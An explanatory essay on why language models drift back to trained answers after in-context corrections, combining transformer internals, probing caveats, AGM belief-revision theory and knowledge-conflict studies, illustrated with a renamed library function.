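# Why language models return to what they learned in training after being corrected in a long context

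## What correcting a model in its context means

A large language model is a program that continues text. It gets its knowledge from training, when an optimisation procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts a huge body of writing well. The weights don't change after release, so the model's knowledge can go out of date. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of men's football, where Argentina were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that final will continue to name Argentina as champions. The easiest way to correct the model is to put the new fact into the text it receives. This often works at first, but in a long session the model can return to the answer it learned in training, even though nobody has withdrawn the correction.

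Suppose a Python library for handling tables renamed one of its functions from `load_frame` to `open_frame` months after a coding model's training ended. A programmer mentions this in her second message. The model confirms the change and writes `open_frame` in the next two scripts. Eighty turns later, after much debugging and a few unrelated questions, she asks for another import routine, and the model uses `load_frame`. The program crashes because that function no longer exists.

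Real libraries often change like this. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected such changes from popular Python libraries. In one, SciPy dropped its own `histogram` function in favor of NumPy's. Models sometimes kept to the outdated usage even when the prompt explained the change. But Ashik and colleagues asked for the code straight away, so their cases concern corrections that failed at the start, which is a different problem from a correction that fails after eighty turns.

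The model receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. To produce its next token, it can use only its weights and what fits in the context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once. The context usually starts with a system prompt, which gives standing instructions from whoever built the application. The programmer's messages follow, along with the model's replies and any files or program output. Her remark about `open_frame` takes up perhaps twenty tokens, and by turn eighty the full context may reach a hundred thousand.

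Without that remark the model would write `load_frame`. This is its training prior, the answer or behaviour it produces from its weights alone when nothing in the context is relevant. Many papers use the term "parametric knowledge", and Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls a clash between this knowledge and the context a "context-memory conflict". A correction is a statement in the context that contradicts the training prior and that the model ought to follow. The definition includes "ought to" because, as Fouilhé and colleagues point out, people also want models to resist false information that an attacker has slipped into a prompt.

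### From the correction to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains the design with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network called a feed-forward layer transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, which should be high for "Louisiana" and low for "banana". The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the procedure again.

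Anything that influences the next token must therefore reach that final vector. When the model has written `data = tables.` and the function's name comes next, information from a remark eighty turns back can reach the position of the full stop only through attention. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel. Each head gives every token so far a weight, using a formula called softmax that makes the weights sum to one, and brings over a mixture of the tokens' contents in those proportions.

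The parts of the network communicate by addition. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, every component adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream. If one leaves out a rescaling step, the vector after *L* layers is

h_L = h_0 + Σ (a_k + m_k), summed over layers k = 1 to L

where h_0 is the token's starting vector, a_k is what attention adds in layer *k*, and m_k is what the feed-forward layer adds. What the programmer said enters the sum through the attention terms. The trained answer comes largely, though not wholly, through the feed-forward terms, since feed-forward layers do much of the work of retrieving facts.

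Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, describe factual recall as a two-step process. Feed-forward layers in the early and middle part of the network first add related facts to the vector at the name in question, such as "New Orleans". Attention heads at the position where the answer is due then extract the fact needed to answer the question. Attention therefore contributes to recall as well as to reading the context. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) scored every head for its contribution to predicting the trained answer, and separately for its contribution to predicting the answer in the context. It called the top five per cent on the first score "memory heads" and the top five per cent on the second "context heads". These labels are approximate. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, takes them to name a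 head's dominant function rather than its only one, and according to Fouilhé and colleagues, heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Facts are also not stored only in the feed-forward layers. Augenstein reports that her group could remove most of the feed-forward neurons they examined without much effect on predictions, and suspects that the attention weights encode part of the knowledge.

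*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) treats the conflict between a correction and the training prior roughly as a competition between recalling a fact and taking up information from the context. Paraselli and colleagues found a more specific mechanism in open models that handle both text and images. When the context contradicted a trained fact about something named in text, attention to the contradiction weakened the feed-forward recall itself. Blocking that attention pushed the models back towards the trained answer, so the capacity for recall was intact and only the incoming information had suppressed it. Their facts concerned celebrities, buildings and artworks, so it is only a reasonable guess that a function name in a half-written line of code behaves the same way.

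The programmer's remark doesn't change the model's weights, only the vectors computed in her session. A new conversation, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, starts from the same state as the last one. Within the session, the model uses the same weights for its hundred-thousandth token as for its first. It can therefore still produce `load_frame` at any later step, and the correction has to take effect again each time the name comes up. Jeripity Venkata, drawing on earlier work, lists two ways this can fail: attention heads stop attending to the relevant context, or feed-forward layers overwrite the information from it with the trained fact.

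The model's reply, "Understood, I'll use `open_frame`", only adds text to the context. This helps to the extent that later steps can attend to the reply as well as to the original correction. Each script that uses the new name helps in the same way, but a single slip puts the old name, `load_frame`, into the context, where later steps can copy it.

### Belief as a summary of behaviour

Saying that the model "believes" the function has a new name is convenient shorthand. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) define a model as believing a fact if it behaves as if it does. In this sense, a model believes whatever it treats as true in its answers and actions at a given point in a context. The word implies nothing about inner experience.

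Answers and actions can come apart. A model might name `open_frame` when asked and still write `load_frame` in a script. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer a way of deciding whether talk of belief is any use in such a case. They treat a belief as a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, infer it from some of the model's responses, and check whether it predicts the others. For a yes-or-no decision *j* they assume

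logit Pr(yes to decision j | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), β_j measures how closely the decision tracks the belief, and α_j shifts the point at which the model switches from no to yes. Applied to the example, one value of *z* should account for the name the model gives, the name it writes, and whether it flags `load_frame` as a mistake when it reviews someone else's code. If each of these needed its own *z*, "belief" would be the wrong word.

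Smolin and Wilder found that the description fits highly capable models well and weaker ones much less well. This is a problem because the direct evidence that models return to what they learned in training as a context grows comes mostly from small open models. For those models, "belief" is a less accurate summary, and the answer to any single question is a less reliable predictor of what the model will do next.

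A belief can also be attributed to either the base model or an instance of it, which Smolin and Wilder describe as the model together with a particular text in its context window. The training prior belongs to the base model. A correction changes only the instance, so a corrected instance can treat `open_frame` as right while the same weights produce `load_frame` when the context window is empty.

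### Accepted, lasting, replaced

At turn three, the programmer might have been satisfied that the correction had worked. She could observe acceptance then, meaning that the model answers in line with the correction when asked straight after it. At that point the correction is among the latest things in a short context, which is about as favourable a position as it will ever have.

Only a later test can show whether the correction lasts. The failure of interest is reversion, a return to the training prior after the model has accepted the correction, with no new evidence for the prior. A model that never took up the new name has nothing to revert from. A return to the old name also doesn't count if the programmer has since pasted in a colleague's scripts that use `load_frame` throughout, because the model may be following what it has just read, as a person might. Debugging and small talk give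 the model no reason to go back, and formal theories of belief revision require that a belief be kept when new information is consistent with it.

When a correction fails, the model can make several different errors. Suppose the programmer first misremembered the new name as `read_frame` and then corrected it. A model that writes `read_frame` at turn eighty has returned a stale value, which is an earlier value from the context that a later one replaced. This error need not involve training. The model may also invent a function that has never existed, or leave out the required function. Ashik and colleagues count these two errors separately from each other and from the use of old functions. All of these errors can crash the script or make its result wrong, but they have different causes, so a fix for one may not help with another.

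### What a probe can show

A model's behaviour doesn't show how it represents a correction. A model that writes `open_frame` might represent the new name much as it represents any fact from training, or it might represent the correction as false and use the new name anyway because the prompt contains it. Researchers often train a linear probe to tell these cases apart.

A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that predicts a property of the text from a vector inside the model. To build one for truth, a researcher feeds the model many statements labelled true or false, records the vector *h* at a chosen layer for each, and fits a direction *w* and an offset *b* so that the score w · h + b is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The probe can then score a new statement, such as "the function's name is `open_frame`". In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder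 and colleagues (2025) fitted their probe on 200 true and false multiple-choice questions, using the vector at the last token. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the method to using only a brain scan to judge whether a person believes a claim.

High accuracy shows that a linear classifier can read the information at that layer. Even this needs a check, since a flexible enough probe can learn patterns of its own, and Barez and colleagues recommend comparing it with a probe trained on random labels. High accuracy does not show that the model uses the information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) points out that the features a true/false probe relies on can be largely different from those that drive the model's answer. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene by deleting the direction from the vector, or swapping in its value from another text, and see whether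 the output changes.

Negative probe results are even weaker evidence, because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes, information can be present in a form that no linear probe recovers. A probe that distinguishes a fact in the prompt from a fact learned in training has not necessarily detected disbelief either. The difference may come from some incidental feature of how the model got the fact, as Slocum and colleagues caution about the facts they implanted.

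Probes are also harder to interpret in long contexts. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a direction separating true from false answers at the start of a conversation can reverse by the end for questions on the conversation's topic, while staying roughly the same for general-knowledge questions. They lean towards the view that the model is playing a role cued by the conversation, rather than that its knowledge has changed. If a probe scores `load_frame` as correct at turn eighty, the model may have reverted, or the direction may no longer represent what it did at turn one.

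## What a lasting correction must satisfy

Whether a model has made a mistake at turn eighty depends on what it should have retained after turn three. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of this for idealised reasoners in 1985, called AGM after their initials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), AGM and the work that grew out of it still form the core of research on belief revision. AGM wasn't designed for language models and fits them imperfectly, but it gives exact conditions for a correction to last.

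### Belief sets and preservation

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set *K* of sentences in a formal language, closed under logical consequence. If *K* contains "`load_frame` no longer exists" and "the import script calls `load_frame`", it also contains "the import script calls a function that no longer exists". Cn(*A*) denotes everything that follows logically from a set of sentences *A*, so a belief set is any set *K* for which *K* = Cn(*K*).

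A belief set can change in three ways. Expansion, written K + a, adds a sentence *a* with its consequences and removes nothing, so K + a = Cn(K ∪ {a}). Contraction, written K ÷ a, removes *a* and adds nothing. A programmer who said "I'm no longer sure `load_frame` exists" would be asking for a contraction, and *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, a study from 2026, tests how models handle support that somebody withdraws. Revision, written K * a, adds *a* and removes whatever has to go for the result to be consistent. A correction calls for revision. The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds it from the other two operations:

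K * a = (K ÷ ¬a) + a

To accept that `load_frame` is gone, the agent first gives up the belief that it's valid and then adds the opposite.

Contraction usually takes more than deleting one sentence, because other sentences may jointly imply the one that has to go. AGM doesn't dictate which of these the agent drops. It lays down postulates that any reasonable way of choosing must satisfy. Revision has six basic ones, and two of them are enough to show what is wrong with reversion:

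- Success: a ∈ K * a.
- Vacuity: if ¬a ∉ K, then K * a = K + a.

Success requires the agent to believe what it has just learned. Vacuity requires that if the new sentence is consistent with what the agent already believes, the agent simply adds it. The agent therefore keeps all its earlier beliefs in such cases, a principle that Lin calls Preservation in *Belief Revision Theory*.

Now let K₀ be what the model believes from training and *c* the correction. After the correction its belief set is K₁ = K₀ * c, which contains *c* by Success. Let t₁, t₂, …, tₙ be the statements in the text that follows, and suppose that together they are consistent with K₁. At each step Vacuity applies, so the agent only ever adds:

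K₁ * t₁ * t₂ * … * tₙ = Cn(K₁ ∪ {t₁, t₂, …, tₙ})

The set on the right contains *c* for every *n*. It is also consistent, so it can't contain the old belief that *c* contradicts. Much of the filler in a real session, such as thanks or a request to tidy the comments, makes no claim about the world. Lin treats receiving no information as receiving a tautology, a sentence true in every case, and revising by a tautology leaves a consistent belief set unchanged. So if the model returns to `load_frame` after eighty turns of text that contradicts nothing it believes, it has violated preservation.

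This argument doesn't depend on the most disputed part of AGM, the Recovery postulate for contraction, under which an agent who removes a belief and then restores it gets all its original beliefs back. But preservation also has critics. Lin adapts a case from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker in which someone believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. She learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, so she gives up her beliefs about those two and keeps the one about Satie. Then she learns that Verdi and Satie are compatriots. This is consistent with her beliefs, since she no longer rules out that Verdi is French, so preservation requires her to keep believing that Satie is French. Yet it seems reasonable for her to stop being sure of it.

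I think the composer case has little bearing on neutral filler. The news about Verdi and Satie is consistent with the belief she drops, but it is also evidence about Satie's nationality. A request to tidy the comments is not evidence about a function's name. Someone who rejects preservation because of the composer case can therefore still accept the narrower principle that a belief should survive irrelevant text.

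### A surprise about something else

In real sessions, new information can also contradict what the model believes. Suppose the model believes that the sales file separates its columns with commas, and at turn fifty an error message shows that it uses semicolons. Vacuity no longer applies because this contradicts the belief set, and AGM alone does very little to protect the earlier correction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an extreme agent that satisfies the postulates for revision but, whenever an input contradicts its beliefs, throws them all away and keeps only the input and its consequences. That agent would forget the new function name when it learned about the semicolons. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2020), in *Incompatibilities between Iterated and Relevance-Sensitive Belief Revision*, point out that AGM constrains two revisions in a row only where the second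 input is consistent with the result of the first.

In the other cases, the result depends on what the agent would fall back on, which theorists describe with possible worlds. A world assigns true or false to every statement the language can express. Let *p* be "the old function name is valid" and *q* be "the file uses commas". There are then four worlds: pq, p¬q, ¬pq and ¬p¬q. The agent ranks them by plausibility and believes whatever is true in all the most plausible ones. To revise by *a*, it considers only the worlds where *a* is true and believes whatever is true in all the most plausible of those. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proved in 1991 that the AGM postulates describe exactly the agents that revise in this way.

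AGM therefore settles which worlds come first after a revision but leaves the order of the rest open, and the next revision depends on that order. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four postulates to constrain it. They apply to a state *S*, which includes the ranking as well as the belief set B(S). For a first input *a* and a second input *b*:

- DP1: if *b* entails *a*, then B(S * a * b) = B(S * b).
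- DP2: if *b* entails ¬a, then B(S * a * b) = B(S * b).
- DP3: if a ∈ B(S * b), then a ∈ B(S * a * b).
- DP4: if ¬a ∉ B(S * b), then ¬a ∉ B(S * a * b).

DP1 makes an input redundant when a more specific one follows it, and DP2 lets the later of two contradictory inputs prevail. Under DP3, if the agent would believe *a* after learning *b* alone, then learning *a* first can't stop it from doing so. DP4 is the matching condition for not rejecting *a*. A fifth postulate strengthens DP3 and DP4:

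- Independence: if ¬a ∉ B(S * b), then a ∈ B(S * a * b).

Yi Jin and Michael Thielscher proposed Independence, and Booth and Meyer (2011) proposed it separately in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*. It is now a standard addition to the other four postulates, and *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) lists it as such.

None of the five postulates guarantees that the agent will keep the programmer's correction. Suppose p means that the old name is valid, q means that the file uses commas, and the agent starts with the ranking pq, p¬q, ¬pq, ¬p¬q, from most to least plausible. It believes both p and q, and would give up q before p. It then learns ¬p, followed by ¬q, which means that the file uses semicolons. DP1 and DP2 don't apply, because ¬q entails neither p nor ¬p. Whether the other three apply depends on what the agent would believe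 if it learned only ¬q. It would still believe p, because p¬q is the most plausible world with semicolons. DP3 applies only if the agent would believe ¬p, and DP4 and Independence apply only if it would not believe p, so these three don't apply either.

Other rankings can have the same gap. An agent that never received the correction would normally keep believing its prior after an unrelated surprise, so DP3, DP4 and Independence would not apply. They can help a correction last only when the surprise alone would have made the agent stop believing its prior.

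### Two ways to revise

The postulates leave the case open, so agents that satisfy DP1 to DP4 can disagree about it. In Craig Boutilier's natural revision, the agent moves the most plausible worlds that fit the new input to the front and leaves all the others in their old order. In Abhaya Nayak's lexicographic revision, the agent moves every world that fits the input ahead of every world that doesn't, keeping the old order within each group.

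| | Natural revision | Lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | pq, p¬q, ¬pq, ¬p¬q | pq, p¬q, ¬pq, ¬p¬q |
| After ¬p | ¬pq, pq, p¬q, ¬p¬q | ¬pq, ¬p¬q, pq, p¬q |
| After ¬q | p¬q, ¬pq, pq, ¬p¬q | ¬p¬q, p¬q, ¬pq, pq |

After the correction, both agents rank ¬pq first, so they hold the same beliefs and would answer any question about the function or the file the same way. Then both learn that the file uses semicolons instead of commas. Under natural revision, the highest-ranked world without commas is p¬q, so the agent returns to the old function name even though it has learned nothing new about the function. Under lexicographic revision, the highest-ranked such world is ¬p¬q, so the agent keeps the correction.

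Natural revision has this effect quite generally. By the postulate that characterises it, if the agent's beliefs after learning *a* contradict *b*, then learning *a* and then *b* leaves it with the same beliefs as learning *b* alone. So if the agent has two beliefs from training and would keep each on giving up the other, correcting one and then the other undoes the first correction. If a programmer gave a model that revised this way a list of ten things that had changed since its training, only the last correction would be sure to hold.

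Darwiche and Pearl objected to natural revision with a similar case, which Booth and Meyer retell. Someone sees a strange animal and takes it for a bird, then sees that it is red as it comes closer. When an expert tells her that it isn't a bird, natural revision requires her to stop believing that it is red. Another argument doesn't rest on intuitions about examples. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) recounts work on whether an agent that keeps revising will eventually reach the truth. Under suitable assumptions, lexicographic revision can do this for every problem that any method can solve, while the most conservative form of revision can't always do so. Kevin Kelly called one result of changing too little "inductive amnesia".

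A corrected model shouldn't necessarily revise lexicographically. Booth and Meyer describe someone who can see that an animal is red but not whether it is a bird. A local tells her that if it's red, it's a bird. Then the animal comes closer and she sees that it isn't a bird. She should surely drop the local's rule, but lexicographic revision makes her keep it, because it is more recent than her observation that the animal is red and consistent with her observation that it isn't a bird. She therefore has to conclude that the animal isn't red.

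Booth and Meyer propose restrained revision, which works like natural revision except that when two of the remaining worlds are equally plausible, the agent ranks the one that fits the input higher. This change satisfies Independence and handles both animals. But the ranking in the worked example has no ties, so restrained revision gives the same result as natural revision, and *p* comes back. Satisfying all five postulates therefore doesn't guarantee that a correction will last.

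### Relevance

What seems wrong about losing the correction is that semicolons have nothing to do with function names. Rohit Parikh turned this thought into a postulate in 1999. Peppas, Fotinopoulos and Seremetaki, in *Conflicts between Relevance-Sensitive and Iterated Belief Revision*, state it for beliefs that one can write as a conjunction χ ∧ φ, where the two parts share no vocabulary. If the new information μ uses only the vocabulary of χ, then

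(χ ∧ φ) * μ = (χ ∘ μ) ∧ φ

where ∘ is a revision confined to the vocabulary of χ. The agent revises the part that the news is about and carries the other part over word for word.

After the correction, the agent in the example believes q ∧ ¬p. If χ is *q* and φ is ¬p, the new information ¬q uses only the vocabulary of χ, so relevance requires the result to be ¬q ∧ ¬p, which keeps the correction ¬p. Relevance also gives the intuitive answer for both animals. In each case, just before learning that the animal isn't a bird, the agent believes that it is red and that it is a bird, so she should still believe that it is red.

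Peppas and colleagues proved, however, that given AGM, Relevance is inconsistent with each of DP1 to DP4 and with Independence. Their proof used a language with three basic sentences, and Aravanis and colleagues extended the result to languages of any finite size.

A variant of the example shows how relevance clashes with DP2. The programmer writes in a single message that `load_frame` is gone and that the file uses semicolons (¬p ∧ ¬q). Later she corrects herself and says `load_frame` still works. This contradicts her earlier message taken as a whole, so under DP2 the agent must end up as if that message had never come, believing again that the file uses commas. Under relevance it restores the function name and keeps the semicolons, which is clearly what she wants. Critics had already objected to DP2 for similar reasons. *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation* (2025) reports an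 objection that an agent shouldn't lose its belief that an adder is working when it changes its mind a second time.

Relevance also has a weakness, because it depends on whether beliefs share vocabulary. Darwiche and Pearl imagine a murder committed by either John or Mary, but not both. Evidence arrives against John, and then against Mary. After the first piece of evidence, the agent believes "John did it" and "Mary didn't". These share no vocabulary, so relevance requires the agent to keep believing that John is guilty after the second. Darwiche and Pearl would accept this, since they think the agent should conclude that both were involved. But if there was good reason to think that only one person did it, evidence against Mary is also evidence in John's favour. Anyone testing a correction with an unrelated surprise should therefore check that the two are unrelated in fact, not just in wording.

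### A checklist

The theory doesn't supply one set of postulates that a corrected model could satisfy in full, but it does support five more modest requirements.

| Requirement | Basis in the theory | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Success | Asked straight after the correction, the model gives `open_frame` |
| Survival of consistent filler | Vacuity, and so preservation | It still does after eighty turns that contradict nothing it believes |
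| Survival of unrelated surprises | Relevance | It still does after learning that the file uses semicolons |
| Spread to consequences | Closure of the belief set | It expects an old script that calls `load_frame` to crash |
| Openness to genuine counter-evidence | Success, applied to later input | It returns to `load_frame` if a later release restores that name |

Spread is the hardest of these to specify, because which beliefs should change depends on how the agent connects them. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with Abe and Bob, who both believe the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob believes she will vote with her party, whatever it decides. When both learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob doesn't, and neither has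 made a mistake. A fair test of spread therefore has to use consequences that follow from the correction together with beliefs the model has been shown to still hold.

It also matters whether the correction fixes an old error or reports a change in the world. Theorists call the first "revision" and the second "updating". Suppose you know that there is either a book or a magazine on the table, but not both. If someone tells you it's a book, you can conclude that there is no magazine. If they tell you that they have just put a book there, you can't, because the magazine may have been there already. The renamed function is a change of this second kind. One way to handle updates is to attach a time to each belief, so that the model's trained belief about the old version of the library remains true. `load_frame` fails in the new version but still works in the old one, so a model that rewrites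 a script meant for the old version has applied the correction too widely.

The fifth requirement rules out an easy way of meeting the second and third. *Elementary Iterated Revision and the Levi Identity* (2019) mentions an operation called irrevocable revision, under which the agent keeps every earlier input after any later revision. This would make all corrections last, including mistaken ones, and the programmer could never get the model to accept that a new release had brought `load_frame` back.

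### How well the theory fits a language model

In AGM, the agent stores a belief set, and each input acts on it. A language model stores no such set, so we can only reconstruct one from its answers and actions.

Part of this difference is easy to accommodate. Two contexts can produce the same answers now but different answers after more text is added, just as the natural and lexicographic agents agreed until they heard about the semicolons. This is why Darwiche and Pearl applied their postulates to states that contain more than a belief set. For a language model, one can treat the weights and context together as the state, and adding text as the revision.

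When an AGM agent accepts that `load_frame` is gone, it removes the old belief, and only a further revision can bring it back. A correction in the context, however, leaves the trained answer in the model's weights. The closest formal counterpart may be a belief base, a set of sentences that need not include everything that follows from them. One can add a sentence that contradicts the base and then restore consistency by discarding something, a step called consolidation. Reading a correction is rather like adding the sentence without consolidating. An AGM agent satisfies preservation by leaving its beliefs alone, while a language model has to settle the conflict in favor of the correction every time the function name comes up. I take this as a reason to test preservation in models rather than drop it, since the programmer needs working code however the model arrives at it.

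A model's answers also depend on degrees of probability, whereas an AGM agent either believes a sentence or doesn't. Suppose the probability of the corrected name, `open_frame`, falls from 0.95 to 0.6 over eighty turns. If the software always picks the most likely token, a yes-or-no test shows no change, although the correction is much closer to failing. If the software picks at random according to the probabilities, the old name may already appear in some scripts. Bayesian conditioning, the standard rule for revising probabilities, handles degrees directly, but rankings of worlds can also represent them.

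*Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (Camargo, 2026) gives each world a whole number, with 0 for the most plausible. One of its operators adds one to the number of every world in which the input is false, then shifts the numbers so that the lowest is 0 again. If the four worlds of the example start at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and each correction applies this operator to ¬p, the agent still believes *p* after one correction, is undecided after two, and believes ¬p after three. It then believes ¬p only by a margin of one, so a single statement to the contrary would leave it undecided again. Learning about the semicolons doesn't undo the correction, because it adds one to both pq and ¬pq. This agent violates Success, since it doesn't accept a correction the first time. The example also shows that two agents can accept the same correction but hold it with very different strength.

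### Corrections that deserve to fail

A more serious problem with the success postulate is that it requires the agent to accept every input, even though some corrections are false. The programmer may have misread the release notes, or the claim may come from an attacker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several theories of non-prioritised revision, which don't require the agent to accept all new information.

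In credibility-limited revision, the agent revises its beliefs as usual if the input is in a set *C* of credible sentences, and otherwise leaves them unchanged. In screened revision, which David Makinson proposed, the agent accepts only inputs that are consistent with a core of beliefs that no input can dislodge. Selective revision lets the agent accept part of an input *a*. A function *f* weakens *a* to something the agent can believe, and the agent revises by *f(a)* instead. For example, a model told that every function in the library has a new name might accept only that `load_frame` has one.

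These theories show that the checklist can be repaired by requiring acceptance only for corrections the model ought to follow, and applying the other four requirements once the model has accepted a correction. They don't provide a way to decide what is credible, which is most of the difficulty for a language model.

Rejecting a correction is different from accepting it and later reverting. A model that answers at turn three, "I can't find that change in the documentation you pasted, so I'll keep `load_frame` for now", has rejected the correction, perhaps rightly. If it accepts the correction but goes back to the old name at turn eighty, the same justification doesn't apply, because nothing in the intervening text made the programmer less credible. The model may in effect be reassessing her credibility each time it writes the name, but then it has reached different conclusions from the same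 evidence.

### Are the postulates only for ideal agents?

One can reply that AGM describes perfectly rational agents, and nobody thought language models were perfectly rational. Defenders of the theory say something similar about people. Camargo holds that when real agents break the postulates, this shows only that their revisions are irrational, not that the theory is wrong. Levi takes a belief set to contain what an agent is committed to believing, and actual agents routinely fail to meet their commitments.

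Lin accepts that most belief revision theories are about ideal agents, but says that someone then has to explain what the ideal means for agents who aren't ideal. Lin's example shows that we can't simply apply preservation to these agents step by step. Someone believes *A*, learns *B*, and for no good reason switches to believing ¬*A*. Later she learns *C*, which is consistent with everything she now believes. Preservation requires her to keep ¬*A*, but she ought to go back to *A*.

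Once a model has gone back to `load_frame` at turn eighty, it would satisfy preservation at turn eighty-one by continuing to use `load_frame`. A tester who compared each turn with the one before would find one violation and then a long run of good behaviour. The tester should instead compare each turn with what the model accepted at turn three.

Much of Lin's challenge is easy to meet in the programmer's case. The programmer wants to know whether she can rely on the model, not whether it is rational or blameworthy, and the checklist describes what relying on it would involve. Failing some requirements is more excusable than failing others. No real system can achieve full closure under logical consequence, and Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, note that exact AGM revision is computationally intractable in the worst case. It would be unreasonable to expect the model to foresee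 every script that the new name will break. But keeping the new name through eighty turns of filler doesn't require that kind of deduction. The model only has to keep using one sentence that is still in its context window, and it has already shown that it can.

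## Checking that the model has accepted the correction

If the programmer first tests the model at turn eighty and gets the old name, `load_frame`, she can't tell whether the correction faded or the model never accepted it. She should therefore test the model right after correcting it, when a model that meets the success postulate will already give the new name. One question may not be enough, because whether a model follows its context depends on how the new information is written and on what the prompt asks for. A model may also give the new answer to one question and use the old one elsewhere, or drop the new one as soon as somebody doubts it.

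### Two early studies that disagreed

The first large experiments gave opposite answers to whether models follow a context that contradicts their training. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name, usually of the same type. A passage that had the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 now had it declaring war on Taiwan. When they asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and scored the results with a memorisation ratio:

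M = f_old / (f_old + f_new)

Here f_old is how often the model gives the trained answer and f_new is how often it gives the answer in the context.

Their main model was T5, an early language model that they fine-tuned to answer questions from a passage. After training on one set of questions, it gave the old answer up to 20% of the time, and after training on a set about news stories, up to 75%. Larger versions were more likely to give the old answer rather than the new one. On questions like those in training, M rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights. The ratio leaves out the many answers that were neither old nor new. For example, given a passage in which "El Pollo Loco" meant "Chile", the model said it meant "the oiled bird".

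Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found almost the reverse. They asked eight models questions without giving them any passage, and had each model write out the background to its answer. ChatGPT then invented a fluent passage supporting a different answer. One passage described Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and mentioned its royal palace and a listing on the government's website. On questions about named people, places and works, M was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 2.6% for a small Llama 2 model when the models saw two passages for the new answer and none for the old one.

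The use of different models can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ, because Xie and colleagues also tried swapping words on their own models, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 mostly kept to their trained answers. In one altered sentence, London was the capital of the USA and had the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. The rest of such a sentence still supports the old answer, which gives a model some reason to distrust the new one.

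Another reason T5 ignored its passages is that Longpre and colleagues had trained it on search results that didn't always contain the answer. They found that worse search results in training led the model to rely more on memory.

Even fluent evidence lost much of its effect when the context also supported the trained answer. With one passage on each side, M rose to 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4. GPT-4 still chose the trained answer about half the time when two of the three passages opposed it. The programmer could accidentally create this situation by correcting the function's name and then pasting in an old script that calls `load_frame`.

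### Coherence, plausibility and the task

Fouilhé and colleagues tested the effect of coherence in 31 models by replacing a one-sentence false claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. The probability of the answer in the context rose in every model, by between 0.01 and 0.57, with a median of 0.19. The passage was also longer than the sentence, but length alone is an unlikely explanation because unrelated prose of similar length lowered the probability in many of the models.

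A passage can be fluent but implausible. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) call a claim plausible if it fits common knowledge and basic logic. If a model has learned that a boulder made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, Mars's gravity is a plausible alternative, but a dance party is not. The researchers told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge while showing it a passage. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly.

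The same passage can therefore help or harm, depending on the task. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to answer using only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower if the passage contradicted its prior knowledge in an implausible way than if the passage was consistent with that knowledge. When the task was just to copy a sentence, contradictions made little difference.

Jeripity Venkata tested five models from different developers to measure how much the instruction matters. Each model saw a one-sentence false claim, such as a wrong director for a film. In one condition, the prompt contained only the claim and the question. In another, the model had already given its own answer in an earlier turn. Two further conditions used a smaller set of questions and added an instruction, in one to use only the document and in the other to use the model's own knowledge. The table gives the percentage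 of cases in which the model followed the claim.

| Model | Claim alone | After the model's own answer | "Use only the document" | "Use your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

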